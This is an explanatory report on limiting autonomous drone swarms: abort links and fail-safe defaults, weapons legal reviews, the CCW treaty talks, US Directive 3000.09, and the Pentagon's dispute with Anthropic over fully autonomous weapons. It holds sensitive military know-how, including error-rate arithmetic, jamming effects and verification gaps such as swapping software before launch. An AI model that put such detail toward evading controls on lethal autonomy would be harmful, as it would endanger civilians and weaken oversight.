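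Caps on swarm size can make an attack fail against a well-defended enemy. If a ship can shoot down 20 drones, a swarm of 15 achieves nothing, while a swarm of 30 gets ten through. Caps are also easy to evade. A commander limited to ten drones per swarm can launch ten swarms, and if they all run the same software, one error can appear in all of them. A useful cap would therefore apply to the total number of drones in the operation that run the same software.

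### Stopping an attack

A working abort link lets a commander act on the duty to suspend an attack when civilians appear, but the order has to reach every drone. Suppose each message has an independent 40% chance of being lost, about the rate in the outdoor tests by Phillips and colleagues. If the operator sends the order five times, about one drone in 100 will miss it. Sending it ten times gives a 99% chance that every drone in a swarm of 100 receives it. At two messages a second, that takes five seconds, and in that time a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres.

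Radio signals can reveal where the drones or their operators are, and jamming can block the order every time it is sent. The radio link also helps only if someone notices a reason to use it.

Designers therefore need a safe default for when the link fails. One option is to make permission to attack expire unless the operator's equipment keeps renewing it. If the equipment sends a message twice a second and a drone stops attacking after ten seconds without one, ordinary losses will hardly ever interrupt an attack, since the chance of losing 20 messages in a row is about one in 90 million. Under jamming, the drones could keep attacking for up to ten seconds before stopping.

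Armies will find this default the hardest limit to accept, because an enemy can stop the swarm by jamming its radio link, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. V2Us without radios could not use such a rule.

A narrower rule would let a drone that lost contact continue towards a target that a person had already confirmed, but not look for a new one. The army would give up only autonomous target selection and could still use terminal guidance under jamming. But nobody could call off an attack that became unlawful after the link failed, so the rule suits fixed targets such as radar stations better than moving ones such as trucks.

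### Warships at sea and fighters in a town

The same limits work very differently in different places.

| Limit | Warships at sea | Fighters in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A large area may hold few civilian vessels | One block may hold hundreds of residents |
| Duration | Other vessels are usually visible from far away | A person can step out of a doorway at any moment |
| Target type | Usually follows from the type of ship | Depends on conduct and condition |
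| Number of drones | Many, to overcome defences | Few per target, and each extra drone adds risk |
| No civilians nearby | Plausible away from ports and shipping lanes | Seldom plausible |
| Abort link | Hard to maintain over long distances | Shorter distances, but buildings block signals |
| Default if the link fails | Drones can come down in the sea | Falling or landing drones endanger residents |

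Suppose a patch of sea holds five warships and 20 civilian vessels, and the software flags 95% of warships and 1% of civilian vessels. On average it flags 4.75 warships and 0.2 civilian vessels, so 96% of the flagged ships are military. With the same error rates in a town of 20,000 civilians and 200 fighters, it flags 190 fighters and 200 civilians. Software would probably be less accurate with people than with ships. If it wrongly flagged 5% of civilians, it would flag 1,000 of them.

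A mistake at sea can kill more people at once. If the average civilian vessel carried 50 people, the expected 0.2 wrongful selections would endanger ten people on average. That is far below the figure for the town, but one ferry with 500 people would raise it. A warship may also belong to a neutral country, or its crew may be trying to surrender. Many merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, which gives the software a second source to check. However, small fishing boats often do not, and an enemy can broadcast a false identity.

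A commander can apply most of these limits together at sea and still have a useful weapon, but limits strict enough to protect residents in the town would leave the swarm with almost nothing to attack unless a person chose each target.

### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States review their own weapons, and the article does not require them to publish the results. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton (2026) in *Winning by the Rules*.

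Lawyers who review only the individual drone will miss much of what makes a swarm dangerous. Shared readings, for example, can make a majority vote far less reliable without making any one drone less accurate. Reviewers therefore have to examine the composition rule and decide whether a unit may change it in the field, because a swarm that passed review with majority voting is in effect a different weapon if soldiers can switch it to "any one suffices".

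Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version of a machine-learning system can take longer than developing the next one, and that small changes in training data can significantly alter the system's behaviour. If an army retrains its software every week and a review takes six weeks, it must use either software that is at least six weeks old or versions that nobody has finished reviewing.

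One solution is to review the update process as well as the weapon. The review would state which changes need new approval, which tests every version must pass and who can withdraw a bad one. Some tests would be quick enough to repeat for every weekly update, such as running each version on recorded video of 31,000 civilian vehicles. Flight tests of the whole swarm would take too long, because the 300 flights needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take a month at ten flights a day. Reviewers could reasonably allow frequent updates to recognition software but require a new round of flights whenever an update changes how the drones coordinate.

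Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside weapons companies, so that review happens during development instead of starting at the end. Early advice could prevent expensive redesigns. But companies would decide whether to follow it, so the state would still need independent reviewers with the power to refuse approval.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the necessary information. The military services may not repeat a safety review unless a "material change" creates new risk. These rules may be sensible for an interceptor that attacks drones in the air. If armies extended them to swarms that attack targets on the ground, they would have to decide whether retraining a swarm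 is a material change. It should count as one, because it can alter which vehicles the swarm selects.

A review should also cover the records a swarm keeps. For each attack, investigators would need the software version, each drone's reading, the origin of any shared information and the instructions people gave. Without these records, they could not tell whether the seven V2Us over Velykyi Burluk each decided separately or copied a single decision. Attack drones usually destroy themselves, so each would have to send its record to another drone or an operator before it struck.

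### What states disagree about in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricts all others. The ban on targeting people would rule out the swarm in the town but not the swarm at sea, which would only be restricted. This ban is simple, because nobody would have to measure how well software recognises a fighter, but it would be a considerable military disadvantage in a war like Ukraine's, where stopping infantry assaults is one of the main uses of drones.

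A ban on "unpredictable" weapons is harder to apply to a swarm, because some unpredictable coordination, such as which drone strikes which chosen tank, puts no civilian at risk. A workable ban would have to focus on effects that matter to civilians, such as what the swarm might hit, where and when.

The United States holds that existing law is sufficient and prefers non-binding guidance. There are good arguments for this position. The duty of distinction already applies to every weapon, detailed rules may become outdated as software improves, and a ban might rule out weapons that could spare civilians. However, existing law sets no specific limits on how large an area a swarm may search, how long it may search, or how often it may misidentify targets. A state can therefore set itself lenient limits when judging its own weapons, and non-binding guidance would not stop it.

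Anews reported that the experts at the CCW talks agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle its legal status. Their text includes the working description of autonomous weapons discussed earlier but not the references to predictability and reliability, so it gives little support to the ICRC's first ban. Campaigners nevertheless argued in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the text was a sufficient basis for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

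The review conference of 16 to 20 November did not grant a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it.

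Some delegations refused to let the mandate say "negotiate", so the conference compromised on "develop", its president said in remarks reported by Yeni Şafak. The experts will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol, but any state that opposes one now will be able to block it.

Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations, Anews reported. A treaty made there could set a standard, as the ban on anti-personnel landmines has done. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced swarms might stay out.

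### Are some swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn instead proposes classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He argues that these swarms, like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, can kill on a large scale and cannot be controlled well enough to keep them from harming civilians.

Whether drone swarms are comparable in scale to weapons of mass destruction is disputable. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined such weapons as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons of comparable destructive effect. If 1,000 drones each killed two people, the toll of 2,000 would be comparable with that of a large chemical attack. But every drone would have to reach its target, and a definition that included swarms would also cover three autonomous drones carrying grenades unless it set a minimum size. Lack of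 control is not enough to justify the label either. Soldiers and children can both set off landmines, yet states restricted landmines through separate treaties without calling them weapons of mass destruction.

The label's strong stigma might discourage some governments from buying such swarms or supplying them to armed groups. Its direct legal effect would be smaller, because the main treaties each ban or restrict a named kind of weapon and states would still have to negotiate rules for swarms. The label would also cover a swarm that could attack only warships on an empty sea, where Kallenborn himself expects targets to be easier to recognize. Limits on the types of target and the places where swarms can be used would match the danger to civilians more closely.

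### United States policy

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

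A defence official gave a stricter account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This cannot mean a person must approve each attack, because the senior review exists to decide whether the military may build and field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a Pentagon targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", which would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but this describes current practice and does not conflict with the doctrine.

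In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days and then reviewed annually. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text apparently remained in force. However, the Pentagon had withheld its April targeting doctrine from the public, so it may also have updated the directive without announcing it.

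The memorandum could support either stricter or looser rules. It calls for faster adoption of AI but also for "controllable" systems, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A swarm without a radio link could hardly meet that definition in flight. A week after the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if an update shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

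Congress may put several of these limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. It would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep a central register of failures and near misses. Manual control suits a single drone better than a swarm, however. If the software failed in a swarm of 100, an operator could fly one drone by hand while the other 99 still needed instructions. An order that makes every drone hold its fire would be more useful.

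A vote to open Senate debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 in July, and by mid-November staff were negotiating a compromise with the House, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress does not pass a final version before 3 January 2027, the process starts again under Democratic leadership.

The Pentagon is preparing to field many more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date by which a new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating. The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. A larger stock of drones makes it more important to settle the rules before fielding, because one software version could run on all of them.

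### Anthropic's refusal

Companies that supply AI can also limit its use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become critical for defence. But he argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops do. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

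The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes the company from defence contracts. It argued mainly that a commander cannot depend on a model that its maker has trained to refuse certain tasks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later said that no private company should "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

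Courts have split over the government's actions against Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, and blocked a government-wide ban on its products. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of the company (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge said Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against a company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

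The rulings rest on different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the San Francisco case requires the supplier to have a bad motive, while the Washington court held that the other law does not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

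To be safe, a swarm should hold fire by default when its link breaks or its readings conflict. But a commander has to know about that default in advance, and a refusal that the supplier has trained into the model may come as a surprise. If an army chose and tested its own conditions for holding fire, that would address the Pentagon's concern about surprise, but not Anthropic's concern about reliability.

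Anthropic's refusal is unlikely to stop anyone from building a swarm. The drones in earlier sections recognise vehicles using small networks, some of them freely available, without a large model like Claude. A supplier's refusal would matter more for software that plans a whole attack, as the Scout AI system did in California. But the Pentagon can turn to other companies for such software, and Amodei based his objection about reliability on what models could do at the time.

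### Checking whether anyone complies

Any rule about autonomous weapons is hard to verify, because the difference between a permitted and a forbidden drone can lie entirely in software. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warhead, but two drones with the same hardware may differ only in a setting that decides whether the software waits for a person's approval. An operator could change that setting minutes before launch. Loading a small recognition network like Scaleout's also takes less than ten seconds over an ordinary 10-megabit connection.

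States do not agree on what they would be checking. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over what "autonomous weapons" means. If a drone can select targets by itself but standing orders forbid soldiers to use that function, an inspector who examines the drone will find the capability but not the orders.

Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of each drone's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, with that of an approved version. If 100 of an army's 1,000 drones ran unapproved software, a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But this works only if the army admits inspectors and does not replace the software after they leave. Few armies would show an enemy's inspectors the software that selects targets, since it could reveal how to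 deceive the drones.

Secrecy is already the norm without a treaty. In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the Directive 3000.09 review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Although the review procedure was public, outsiders could not tell how often anyone had used it.

Physical limits are easier to check than human control. A drone with a ten-minute battery and a top speed of 20 metres per second cannot fly more than 12 kilometres in still air, and anyone who captures one can confirm this. A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could have called the drone back by radio, although having one does not show that anybody was able or willing to. A treaty that limited battery life or required an abort link would be easier to enforce than one that required "meaningful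 human control", but it would have less bearing on who chose the target.

Attack logs could help investigators after a disputed attack. An army could publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log without revealing the contents. If it later handed over the log, investigators could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the log since that day. They would still depend on the army to record attacks honestly and to hand over logs that might incriminate its own commanders. When a state refuses, investigators have to work from wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.
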